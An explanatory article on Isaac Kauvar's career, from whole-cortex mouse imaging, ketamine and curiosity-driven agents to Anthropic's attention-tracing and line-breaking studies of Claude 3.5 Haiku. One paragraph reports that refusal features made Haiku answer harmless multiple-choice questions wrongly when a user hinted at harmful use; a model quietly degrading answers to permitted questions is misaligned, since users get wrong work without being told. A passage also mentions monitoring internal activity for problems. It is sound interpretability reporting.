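# Isaac Kauvar's research on circuits and geometric representations in Claude

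## What did Isaac Kauvar study before joining Anthropic?

Isaac Kauvar is a neuroscientist and engineer on the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI system between its input and its output. The field exists because engineers train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, until it predicts text well, rather than writing its rules by hand, so nobody can simply read off how it works. Kauvar's papers at Anthropic, all written with teams, study how Claude moves information between words, how it tracks the length of a line of text, and how its internal representations of emotions affect its behavior. Before that, he spent well over a decade at Stanford University, with breaks in industry, and worked for much of that time on a similar problem in brains.

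For his first degree, Kauvar studied engineering physics and did research on solar cells. He did a master's in electrical engineering in 2012 and 2013, then a PhD in the same department with Karl Deisseroth, a psychiatrist and bioengineer, and Gordon Wetzstein, an imaging specialist. Before finishing the PhD in 2020, he also worked on displays at Apple and, in 2019, was an AI resident at Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects. He mostly used graph neural networks there, according to his web page. After the PhD, he became a postdoctoral fellow with Nick Haber in the Stanford Autonomous Agents Lab. By then he was interested in how animals build and use models of the world, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's profile *Isaac Kauvar*. The earliest Anthropic publication with his name on it is from July 31, 2025.

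### Watching the whole cortex at once

Kauvar's doctoral thesis, *Panoptic imaging of distributed neuronal dynamics* (2020), started from the idea, suggested by anatomy, that planning and carrying out an action may involve the whole neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, rather than a few specialized patches. This was hard to test with the microscopes of the time. Those that could resolve single cells were slow and covered a few areas at most, while those that covered the whole surface mixed the light of thousands of neurons into each pixel.

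COSMOS, the technique described by Kauvar, Machado and colleagues (2020) in *Cortical Observation by Synchronous Multifocal Optical Sampling Reveals Widespread Population Encoding*, was a compromise between the two. The researchers used mice in which a sparse set of neurons near the brain's surface made a protein that glows when calcium floods into the cell, as it does when a neuron fires. Labeling only a sparse set kept neighboring cells from blurring together. The researchers also replaced part of the skull with a curved window. Because the brain's surface curves, a lens that focuses on the middle blurs the sides. COSMOS therefore places an array of small lenses with two focal depths in front of a single camera, which records two images side by side, focused about 0.6 millimeters apart. Software merges the sharp parts of each image, and another program separates the resulting video into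 individual flickering sources.

COSMOS recorded an average of 1,195 sources per session at 29.4 frames per second. They are called sources because each one can combine signals from several neurons. Neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to stripes of a particular orientation, and neighbors often prefer different orientations, so a source that mixes several cells should be less selective. By comparing COSMOS with a microscope that resolves single cells, the team estimated that a source carries the signal of between 1 and 15 neurons.

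Four mice then did a small memory task under the microscope. After a "go" odor, a mouse could lick one of three waterspouts. Only one spout gave the full reward during each block of 15 to 20 trials, and no cue marked it, so the mouse had to remember where the last drops had come from. The activity of 78 percent of the sources differed depending on whether the mouse licked left, center, right or not at all, and those sources were spread across every region under the window. A linear decoder, which predicts the action from a weighted sum of the sources' activity, could track the direction of licking frame by frame on single trials. It did far better than chance even with only 75 sources from any single region, including the visual cortex.

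Cortical activity also reflected the mouse's plans. Decoders predicted which spout the mouse would favor from activity in the last 2.2 seconds before the odor, when it had nothing to respond to. This again worked across the cortex, although the result for the parietal region did not hold under the stricter of two statistical controls.

Decoding a plan from the visual cortex does not show that the visual cortex uses it. Kauvar and colleagues also found that they could predict the chosen spout from video of the animals alone, because mouth and whisker movements revealed the choice before any licking began, so part of the neural signal may reflect small preparatory movements. They offered two explanations for the signal's spread across regions: either many regions supply information that the motor cortex assembles into a plan, or the motor cortex makes the plan and sends a copy to the other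 regions. They could not distinguish between these explanations from their recordings.

A methodological finding from the same data seems to have stayed with Kauvar. When the team averaged over trials of the same kind, activity in distant parts of the cortex appeared to rise and fall together, but in the unaveraged recordings the correlations were much more local. Averaging made the cortex look more unified than it was at any given moment.

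In *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a 2022 review subtitled "the forest and the trees", Machado, Kauvar and Deisseroth built a general argument on such results. The state of each part of a brain depends on the others, so conclusions from a handful of neurons in one region may not hold elsewhere. Whole-brain methods such as functional MRI are orders of magnitude too coarse to show cells. The review therefore recommends measuring cellular activity in many regions at the same time, but it also describes how such data can mislead. Two slowly varying signals can correlate strongly even when they are unrelated, as in the review's example of a neuron and the price of a cryptocurrency. Summaries can also hide the information a researcher is looking for. Principal component analysis, the standard way to compress the activity of hundreds of neurons into a picture, keeps the directions along which activity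 varies most. In the COSMOS data, information about the reward's location accounted for only a small fraction of the variance, so a picture made that way might have missed it.

### Ketamine, dissociation and emotion

Dissociation is a state in which a person still registers events but feels cut off from them. Trauma, epilepsy and drugs such as ketamine can cause it. In *Deep posteromedial cortical rhythm in dissociation*, Vesuna, Kauvar and colleagues (2020) gave mice ketamine and saw a rhythm of one to three cycles per second in the retrosplenial cortex, near the back of the brain's midline. They saw it in no other cortical region that they imaged. The mice still flicked their paws away from a hot plate but stopped licking them afterwards. Stimulating neurons in the retrosplenial cortex rhythmically with light produced similar behavior without the drug. In one patient with epilepsy, a matching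 rhythm accompanied dissociation before seizures, and electrical stimulation of the area where it occurred induced dissociation.

One patient is weak evidence for the part of that claim about humans. A later study, *Characterizing brain dynamics during ketamine-induced dissociation and subsequent interactions with propofol*, found the rhythm in people on ketamine. It also found the rhythm under the anesthetic propofol with no detectable dissociation, though unconsciousness may have hidden any dissociation that occurred. In *Dissociation and Brain Rhythms*, Grent-'t-Jong, Melloni and Uhlhaas (2021) stressed how hard it is to link a complex psychiatric state to one circuit.

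The lucky patient led to the next project. Deisseroth recounted in The Transmitter's *Eye puffs prompt separable sensory, affective brain responses in mice, people* that the group wanted to produce the split between sensing and feeling on demand, using the same stimulus in mice and people. They chose puffs of air to the eye, which are safe, unpleasant and easy to time.

In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* (Science, 2025), Kauvar, Richman and Liu separated the reaction to the puffs into two parts. Mice and people both blink within about a fifth of a second, then keep the eye partly closed well after a reflex would have ended. The researchers treated this slower closure as the outward sign of an emotional response for several reasons. People described the puffs as "very unpleasant". In mice, the closure built up over a series of eight puffs and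 faded slowly after the last, and a series of puffs also made the animals seek rewards less. In both species, ketamine largely removed the slow closure but left the blink intact, and one participant on the drug found the puff closer to entertaining.

The team analyzed brain recordings from seven people with epilepsy, whose doctors had already implanted electrodes for clinical reasons, and from ten mice with Neuropixels probes, thin needles that detect the firing of individual neurons along their length. The response began with a signal that spread quickly through most of the brain, followed by a slower wave of activity that persisted in a more specific set of regions. In mice, where the timing was clearest, activity rose fast in nearly all regions, but the time it took to decay lengthened from subcortical areas toward the frontal cortex. Ketamine shortened the decay without changing the rise.

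To track a mouse's state over a whole series of eight puffs, the researchers compared the activity of all recorded neurons before and after the series. They used the difference to weight each neuron, then summed the weighted firing at every moment. This sum is a position along a single direction in the space of possible brain activity. It rose with each puff, leveled off, and gradually returned to baseline over tens of seconds. Under ketamine, each puff still produced the initial jump, but the jumps no longer accumulated.

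A simple model accounts for this. Each puff pushes the state toward a ceiling, and between puffs the state decays as x(t) = x₀·e^(−t/τ), where x₀ is its value when the puff ends and τ is a time constant. For illustration, suppose the puffs come three seconds apart. If τ were ten seconds, about 74 percent of the state would be left when the next puff arrived, and the effect would accumulate. If τ were one second, only 5 percent would be left, and every puff would start almost from zero. The team fitted the model to the mouse data, letting only τ differ between the drugged and undrugged conditions, and the fit was close. Models in which ketamine weakened the input or slowed the initial rise fitted badly. Ketamine also shortened the natural timescale of brain activity in both mice and people when there were no puffs.

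Researchers disagree about whether the persistent state is an emotion. In The Transmitter's report, Ralph Adolphs of Caltech praised the protocol but was not convinced that an emotion drives the lingering activity, and wanted to see whether unpleasant images, sounds or smells produce the same pattern. Joseph LeDoux of New York University objected that similar behavior in a mouse does not show what the mouse feels. Deisseroth replied that the human participants described an emotional response, and that psychiatrists routinely work with such descriptions.

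In a control experiment in the paper, mice that heard a neutral tone also showed persistent activity, though it was shorter than after a puff, and ketamine shortened it too. So persistence cannot be what makes a state emotional. Kauvar and colleagues regard it as a general capacity of the brain that emotions depend on, which fits the data. The evidence that ketamine changes the timescale of the activity is strong, but calling the state emotional depends heavily on what a small number of people said. Emotion came up again in his work at Anthropic, in the 2026 paper on emotion concepts in Claude.

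### Teaching an agent what to remember

With Haber, Kauvar worked on artificial agents and on curiosity. A mouse in familiar surroundings will soon investigate a new object. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) found in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* that one of the best AI agents of the day did not do the same.

The agent belonged to the Dreamer family of reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Dreamer agents train a policy, the rule for choosing actions. They are called "model-based" because they also train a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after a given action. Dreamer stores its experience in a memory called a replay buffer, trains the world model on samples from that memory, and then trains the policy on sequences that the world model generates.

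In the test, a version of Dreamer with a built-in drive to explore spent 500,000 steps in an empty arena before a magenta ball appeared. It took ten times longer to start interacting with the ball than when the ball had been there from the beginning. Mice, by contrast, interact sooner with an object that appears later. Dreamer samples its memories uniformly, so after half a million steps without the ball, it rarely trains on the few memories that include it. The world model therefore learns little about the ball, and so does the policy, which trains on experience imagined by the world model.

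Curious Replay changes how the agent picks its memories:

1. The agent acts for a few steps and stores each new experience with the maximum priority and a replay count of zero.
2. It draws a batch of memories, each with a probability proportional to its priority.
3. It trains on the batch and records the world model's loss L on each memory, a measure of how badly the model predicted it.
4. It gives each memory in the batch a new priority, p = c·β^v + (|L| + ε)^α, where v is the number of times the agent has already replayed it, and then raises v by one.

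The first term favors memories the agent has seldom replayed. With the published settings, c = 10,000 and β = 0.7, it is 10,000 after the first replay, falls by 30 percent with each further replay, and is about 8 after the twenty-first. The second term favors memories the world model still gets wrong. The exponent α, set to 0.7, controls how strongly it favors them, and ε is a small constant that keeps the term above zero. The method uses curiosity to choose which memories the agent replays, whereas curiosity usually means a bonus that sends an agent toward unfamiliar places.

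With this change, the agent was interacting with the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times sooner. A larger test used Crafter, a survival game in which a player must gather wood to make a pickaxe, use the pickaxe to get stone, and so on up a chain of achievements. DreamerV3 with Curious Replay scored 19.4 percent, the best published result in 2023, compared with 14.5 percent for DreamerV3 alone and around 50 percent for humans. An older scheme that ranks memories by errors in predicted reward reached 17.0 percent, so about half of the gain did not need curiosity. On the 20 tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated movement problems in which the environment never changes, DreamerV3 did about equally well with and without Curious Replay.

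Kauvar and colleagues acknowledged one limitation, that what is unfamiliar or hard to predict may be irrelevant to the task. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber addressed the related problem of distraction in *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024), using gradients, a tool from interpretability, to make model-based agents more robust. A gradient measures how much a network's output would change if one of its inputs, such as a single pixel, changed slightly, so it shows which parts of an image matter to the network. In one test, driving videos played behind simulated animals that had to run or stand. This paper is the closest on Kauvar's Stanford publication list to his later work at Anthropic.

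### From neurons to language models

A language model such as Claude reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word, word fragment or character. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The model's layers run in sequence, each reading the list and adding to it. The model then uses the final list for the latest token to compute how likely each possible next token is.

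Attention heads move information from one token position to another. When a sentence contains "she", an attention head can bring over information from the name a few words earlier. The other parts of a layer work on each position separately.

A feature is a direction in the model's activity that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. As in the eye-puff study, a direction is a weighted combination of many units, with a single value at each moment. In steering, researchers add a direction to the model's activity, or subtract it, and see how the model's behavior changes.

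Artificial networks give neuroscientists far more access than brains do. COSMOS followed about 1,200 sources. In *CortexCAM*, Cherkkil, Viavattine and colleagues (2026) now record more than 9,000 individual neurons across the cortex of moving mice, a small fraction of the millions there. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, for as many stimuli as they like, with no laboratory work. Machado and colleagues had already recommended a similar approach as a workaround for incomplete brain recordings. They suggested fitting an artificial network to the recordings and studying the network, where every element can be observed. Other neuroscientists have made the same move as Kauvar. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes them taking up interpretability with enthusiasm and bringing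 their tools.

Language models are also much easier to intervene on than brains. Ketamine reaches the whole brain at once, and controlling chosen neurons with light requires genetic modification and optical hardware. In a language model, a researcher can change the activity along one direction, at one token, in one layer, and run the same text again. This makes it possible to test directly whether the model uses the information a decoder finds, a question the COSMOS recordings left open for the brain. Even with complete access, researchers still have to work out which combinations of the enormous number of values computed for each sentence are meaningful, and how they affect one another. When Kauvar first co-authored Anthropic's papers, the company's main tool for this was attribution graphs, which show which features influenced which others on a given prompt.

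## How can a model's computation be traced, and why did attention have to be added?

In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published two companion papers on tracing how a language model gets from a prompt to its next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model. Kauvar is not an author of either paper, although people sometimes credit him with the second. His first Anthropic paper, published four months later, addressed a gap that both left open.

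### Building an attribution graph

Each layer of a model like Haiku has attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. Single neurons are hard to use in an explanation because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a transcoder, a network of features that learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute while keeping few features active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. A transcoder has on the order of a hundred features active at any one token.

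Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", a rough copy of the original. In a test on a small 18-layer model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which correct the transcoder's errors on that prompt. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size shows how much of the explanation is missing. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which record how much each head attended to each token when the original model processed the prompt.

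The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It is also much simpler, because each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and the tokens. A source feature s contributes a_s·w to a target feature, where a_s is how active the source is and w is a fixed weight between the two. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and these contributions as edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behavior explained by about 20 percent.

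Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could have memorized the answer from a similar sentence or first worked out that the state is Texas. The graph showed Dallas features feeding Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also showed some shortcut reasoning.

A graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the right answer by different means than Haiku does, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku gave other state capitals. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, found with a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

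Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This was their judgment rather than a measurement, and all the cases in the paper come from that quarter.

### Why did the model look there?

Frozen attention was one reason that graphs failed. One half of an attention head, the QK circuit, compares the current position (the "query") with each position the head could attend to (the "keys") and gives each key a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The other half, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from the positions with high weights. Freezing attention keeps the weights but omits how the QK circuit produced them. As a result, Ameisen and colleagues write, the graphs account for what information flows between positions "but not why the model moved that information."

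This matters even in a very simple case. Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name, but that was already obvious from the output. The graph doesn't show how the model picked out "Sally" from all the earlier words, which is the interesting part.

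Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied the missing half. Kauvar is the third of its eleven authors. The method relies on a convenient property of the score, which in a standard head, before softmax, is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the query and key positions, and W_QK is the head's fixed weight matrix. The score is bilinear, so if each residual stream is a sum of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts, just as (a + b)(c + d) is a sum of four products.

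A sparse autoencoder provides the parts. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features. At the query position,

x_q = Σ a_i v_i + bias + error

where v_i is the direction of feature i, a_i is how active it is, and the error is whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The key position has a similar sum over features j. Multiplying the two sums out gives one term for every pair of features, one at each position:

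a_i a_j v_iᵀ W_QK v_j

Other terms involve the biases and errors, and all the terms add up exactly to the score. This breakdown is called a QK attribution, and researchers read it by listing the largest terms first.

In this example with invented numbers, two features are active on the second "Aunt" (the query) and two on "Sally" (the key). Each cell is the product of the two features' activities and the head's weight for that pair.

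| Query feature | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle", activity 3 | Key: "first name", activity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "title before a name", activity 2 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| "sadness", activity 1 | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 |

The pairs add up to 3.5. If the bias and error terms add 0.5, the score is 4, and three quarters of it comes from a single pair. Softmax makes weights proportional to e^score, so a word with a score of 1 would get about one twentieth of the weight that "Sally" gets.

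Suppose that another name in the text scored 6. The head would then put little attention on "Sally", although nothing in the table had changed. QK attributions explain the score at each position, but where a head attends depends on how the scores compare. Kamath and colleagues could also calculate attributions for the competing positions, including negative terms that push attention away, but they had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered and had to look through them by hand.

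### Which heads matter?

A large model has many heads at every layer, and most of them have nothing to do with a given edge in the graph. Head loadings measure how much each head contributed. For an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t, the loading of head h is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t)

The first two factors are the features' activations. The bracket measures how well the head's OV circuit, O_h V_h, turns the source feature into the target feature. The last factor is the head's attention weight from the target's position p_t to the source's position p_s. A head gets a high loading only if it attends to the source position and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature.

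The transcoder graphs were unsuited to this calculation because their edges can span many layers, and information can pass through a different head, or none, at each layer. With ten heads per layer, an edge across five layers would have 11⁵ possible routes, more than 160,000, before counting stops at other positions. The researchers instead placed a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighboring layers. An edge then passes through at most one head at a time, which makes the loadings easy to compute.

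The researchers tried two alternatives that build features for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. The method they chose doesn't use transcoders, so the influence of one feature on another through an MLP is no longer a simple sum, and an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt under study.

### Aunts, opposites and exam questions

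These tools showed that the "Sally" case involves two steps. At "Sally" in the first "Aunt Sally", some heads attend to a title just before a first name and copy over the information that this is an aunt's name. Later, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from these heads' QK circuits, Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested generic aunt names.

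The researchers had to intervene on between 3 and 10 percent of the heads to get this effect. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. In support of this, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the others. So a single arrow labeled "induction head" (a head that finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies what followed) in a diagram represents many partly redundant heads. The experiment also didn't show how the model uses word order, which the model would need if the text mentioned several aunts.

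Other cases confirmed guesses from the March paper. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand" (big). Lindsey and colleagues had suspected that certain attention heads turn a meaning into its opposite. Using head loadings, the researchers traced the change to a limited set of heads, driven partly by "opposite" features on the query side. When they suppressed those features, Haiku gave synonyms of "small" instead.

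In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the relevant heads attended to the option 1945 because a "correct answer" feature was active on it. Weakening that feature on 1945 and injecting it into a wrong option changed the model's choice. How the model works out that 1945 is correct remains unclear, because error nodes hide the inputs from other positions.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary notes, includes a follow-up study of multiple choice that bears more directly on safety. On 129 two-option questions that Haiku otherwise answered perfectly, accuracy dropped to 48.1 percent when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. The main explanation came from negative terms in the QK attributions, in which "refusal" features on the query side interacted with "harm detection" features on the key side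 to lower the attention score of the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back up to 93 percent.

### Is a banana yellow?

Haiku responds "Yes" when told to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", and "No" when the color is changed to red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the color of bananas and compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

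The researchers traced "Yes" back to a "correct answer" feature and, before that, to a feature for plausible properties of things. They traced "No" back to a feature for false statements about equalities and, before that, to one for discordant statements. Each chain was active on only one of the two prompts, but both began with much the same mixture of features on the word "banana", many of them fairly generic noun features. Those features did not explain why one chain led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant".

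One group of attention heads, which the researchers named concordance heads, carried the information on the yellow prompt, and a second group, the discordance heads, carried it on the red one. QK attributions showed why. When the heads compare the color word with "banana", the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" do the reverse. The OV circuits of whichever group attends to "banana" then turn that input into "plausible property" in concordance heads or "discordant statement" in discordance heads. The graph could not show this comparison because it treats attention patterns as fixed, and the comparison happens when those patterns are computed.

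To test this, the researchers kept the yellow prompt but changed the heads' input at the color word by adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No", even at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip an answer.

Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads required a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement and all of these checks must pass, while one discordance head is enough to signal a problem. People can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product. Their explanation is plausible, but the paper does not identify what each concordance head would check.

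The same heads also help check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" if the 5 becomes a 6. At "23", a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 is active. Pairing this feature with "5" raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while pairing it with "6" does the opposite. The researchers again saw no clear sign that the model first computes the sum and then compares it with 23. Instead, it seems to recognize that a step of 5 fits.

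There is good evidence that these heads influence the answer, since changing their inputs changes Haiku's answer. Their weights provide further evidence that does not depend on the autoencoders. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive in concordance heads, so similar content at both positions tends to raise the score, and mostly negative in discordance heads. The claim that Haiku does not do the calculation is weaker, because it is based on a handful of short prompts and on finding no sign of the calculation in graphs that are known to be incomplete.

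### Other ways to explain attention

Two university groups have since explained attention scores without training any features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, choose a property, such as belonging to a category, and collect many query-key pairs in which it matches (for example, a request for fruit and the name of a fruit) and many in which it does not. The difference between the average interactions in the two sets shows which directions the head uses for that property.

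In the open model Llama 3.1-8B, each of five categories occupied a single direction. Swapping two items' values along these directions moved attention from one item to the other, though not all of it, so the heads must use other information too. The method also splits each score into an explained and an unexplained part. Its main drawback is that someone must know what to look for, whereas a QK attribution can find a pair of features nobody had thought of.

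*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses the competition between positions with a method called ACC++. The method breaks a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions and measures each earlier component's contribution along them. It then removes the most influential contributions one by one, recalculating the softmax weights each time, until the head's attention to the chosen position falls below a threshold. A contribution therefore counts only if it raises attention to that position relative to the others. On the Dallas prompt, in Google's small open model Gemma-2 2B, ACC++ identified a head that detects geographic associations at "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt.

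The signals ACC++ finds are often hard to put into words. In an automated test with a language model as the judge, 63 percent of them counted as interpretable in GPT-2 Small but only 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models Franco and colleagues tested this way. ACC++ also cannot trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, which transcoders do well.

All these methods explain what a head does on particular prompts, which can be a poor guide to what it does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for browsing a head's behavior across a broad range of text, with QK attributions available for any pair of tokens. The researchers found that one head, which Anthropic had previously studied for its part in measuring the width of a line of text, also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. It attends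 strongly to years only up to 1986, and the researchers did not find out why.

By contrast, none of the examples that most activated the multiple-choice head were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as the right option in a quiz. Another head resembles a discordance head. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, including one foreign city, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others 98 percent of the time. Its behavior was much messier on ordinary text. "Concordance head" is likewise a label for what certain heads did on the study's prompts, and they may well do other things elsewhere.

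Luger and colleagues also explain why attention is still harder to decompose than the MLPs. A transcoder replaces muddled neurons with features that each read and write one direction, but nobody has an equally good replacement for an attention head, which can match and copy along many directions at once. Some behaviors may also be spread over several heads. Because the researchers have so far studied only one pair of tokens at a time, they would miss any behavior that depends on competition between positions.

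Anthropic has meanwhile made this kind of work less central. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. Circuit tracing is part of that program. Over the past year, the team has shifted toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar shift in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

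Lindsey gives two pressing reasons to trace a model's computation. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors need to catch problems from internal activity. Investigators also need to know why a model acted as it did in an incident. A skilled person has to read attribution graphs one prompt at a time, so they are better suited to investigating incidents than to constant monitoring.

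## How does Claude know when to break a line of text?

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs and QK attributions to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to break a line of text. Kauvar is the third of the paper's seven authors.

Much of the text that language models learn from, such as emails, source code and court rulings, has lines of limited width. When the next word would not fit, a new line begins, so a model that predicts such text well has to predict a newline there. A person can see the margin, but Haiku receives only a sequence of tokens that doesn't show how many characters each token has or where the margin is.

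In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters long, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, " aluminum.", needs ten more, counting the space and the period, so Haiku predicts a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, " tin" fits and Haiku writes it. Haiku therefore has to count the characters already in the line, infer the line width from earlier lines alone, and determine the next word's length before writing it.

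The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Counting with attention

An attention head can use the newline at the start of a line to count the characters after it. The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies, and the average length of the tokens alone doesn't grow as the line does. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simplified head that puts all its attention on the last newline by default, with a fixed share, say 5 percent, moving to each later token. The newline adds nothing to the output, and each token adds an amount proportional to its length. After tokens of 5, 3 and 7 characters, the output is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. The output keeps growing until the twentieth token, when no attention is left on the newline.

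Haiku's heads are cruder than this and work as a group. One head in the first layer attends only to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it pushes the estimate toward 5 to 20 characters. Once its attention has left the newline, the line probably has about eight tokens of about five characters each, so the head's default estimate is 40 characters. It lowers that estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads shift their attention away from the newline at other points in the line.

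Together, five heads in the first layer account for 93 percent of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97 percent. In the archival version of the paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) report that attention affects the count four times as much as the MLPs do. The count is still an estimate, and decoders that read it after the second layer are typically off by about five characters.

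### Ten features and one curve

The attribution graph for the aluminum example included two features that were active on "called". One responded when the line had between 35 and 55 characters, the other between 45 and 65. The researchers then measured every feature's average activity at each character count and found ten features that together cover the whole range. Each feature's activity rises and then falls over a span of counts. These spans overlap, so two features are active at most counts, and the spans get wider as the count rises.

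The overlap suggested that the features were approximating something continuous. For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged Haiku's residual stream over many tokens with that count. Six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance among the 150 averages. In that six-dimensional subspace, the averages lie in order along a twisting curve. This is a feature manifold, a curve or surface in a model's activity along which some quantity varies smoothly. The ten features alone closely reproduce the curve, with slight kinks where it passes each feature.

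### Why is one dimension not enough?

A count is hard to store as a single number that grows along one direction. Haiku has to distinguish 41 from 42, so the steps can't be too small, but 150 steps of a reasonable size would make the value for a long line far larger than the value for a short one. Haiku also rescales the residual stream from layer to layer, which squeezes large values together.

A single number also makes it hard to detect the margin, because Haiku has to compare the current count, i, with the line width, k, which it stores at the newline tokens. Attention scores are products, so storing i and k as single numbers would make the score proportional to i × k. After 42 characters, the product would be 2,100 on a 50-character line and 6,300 on a 150-character line, even though the margin is much further away on the longer line. The product keeps growing instead of peaking when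 the line is nearly full.

A circle solves this problem. Suppose that each character corresponds to an angle θ, so that the count sits at angle θi and the width at angle θk. A head's QK matrix can rotate the count forward by ε characters before comparing the two. For points on a circle of radius 1, the dot product is then

cos(θ(i + ε − k))

which peaks when k − i = ε. A head with ε = 8 would respond most strongly at 42 characters of a 50-character line, and also at 142 of a 150-character line.

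Haiku has heads that do something very similar, called boundary heads. A boundary head attends from the current token to the previous newline, most strongly when a certain number of characters remain in the line. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and for widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 that they are unrelated. After the weights of a boundary head's QK circuit act on them, the similarity reaches almost 1, and each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

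A single boundary head is too imprecise, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left in the line as with 17. Haiku therefore uses about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different offset. Each head's output changes most over a different range of distances, so their sum can distinguish between all the distances that matter.

### Why does the curve ripple?

A plain circle would still be a poor way to store 150 counts. Neighbors would be only 2.4 degrees apart, with a similarity of cos(2.4°), or about 0.999. A larger angle per character would separate neighbors but put some distant counts at the same point, as 10 and 25 would be at 24 degrees per character.

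Extra dimensions make it possible to combine slow and fast rotations. For illustration, take five dimensions, with one holding a constant, two holding a circle that turns once over the whole range, and two holding a circle that turns twice. If all five count equally, the similarity of two points separated by an angle φ on the slow circle is

(1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ) / 5

This falls from 1 to 0 by 72 degrees, whereas a plain circle takes 90. It then overshoots to −0.25 at about 104 degrees and rises to 0.2 at 180. The overshoot comes from making a sharp peak with only a few rotations. In signal processing this is called ringing, and in space it appears as ripples in the curve.

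Haiku's representations of the counts show the same pattern. Each one resembles its neighbors, points away from those somewhat further off, and slightly resembles those further still. Gurnee and colleagues also got ripples when they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its nearest neighbors and repelling the rest.

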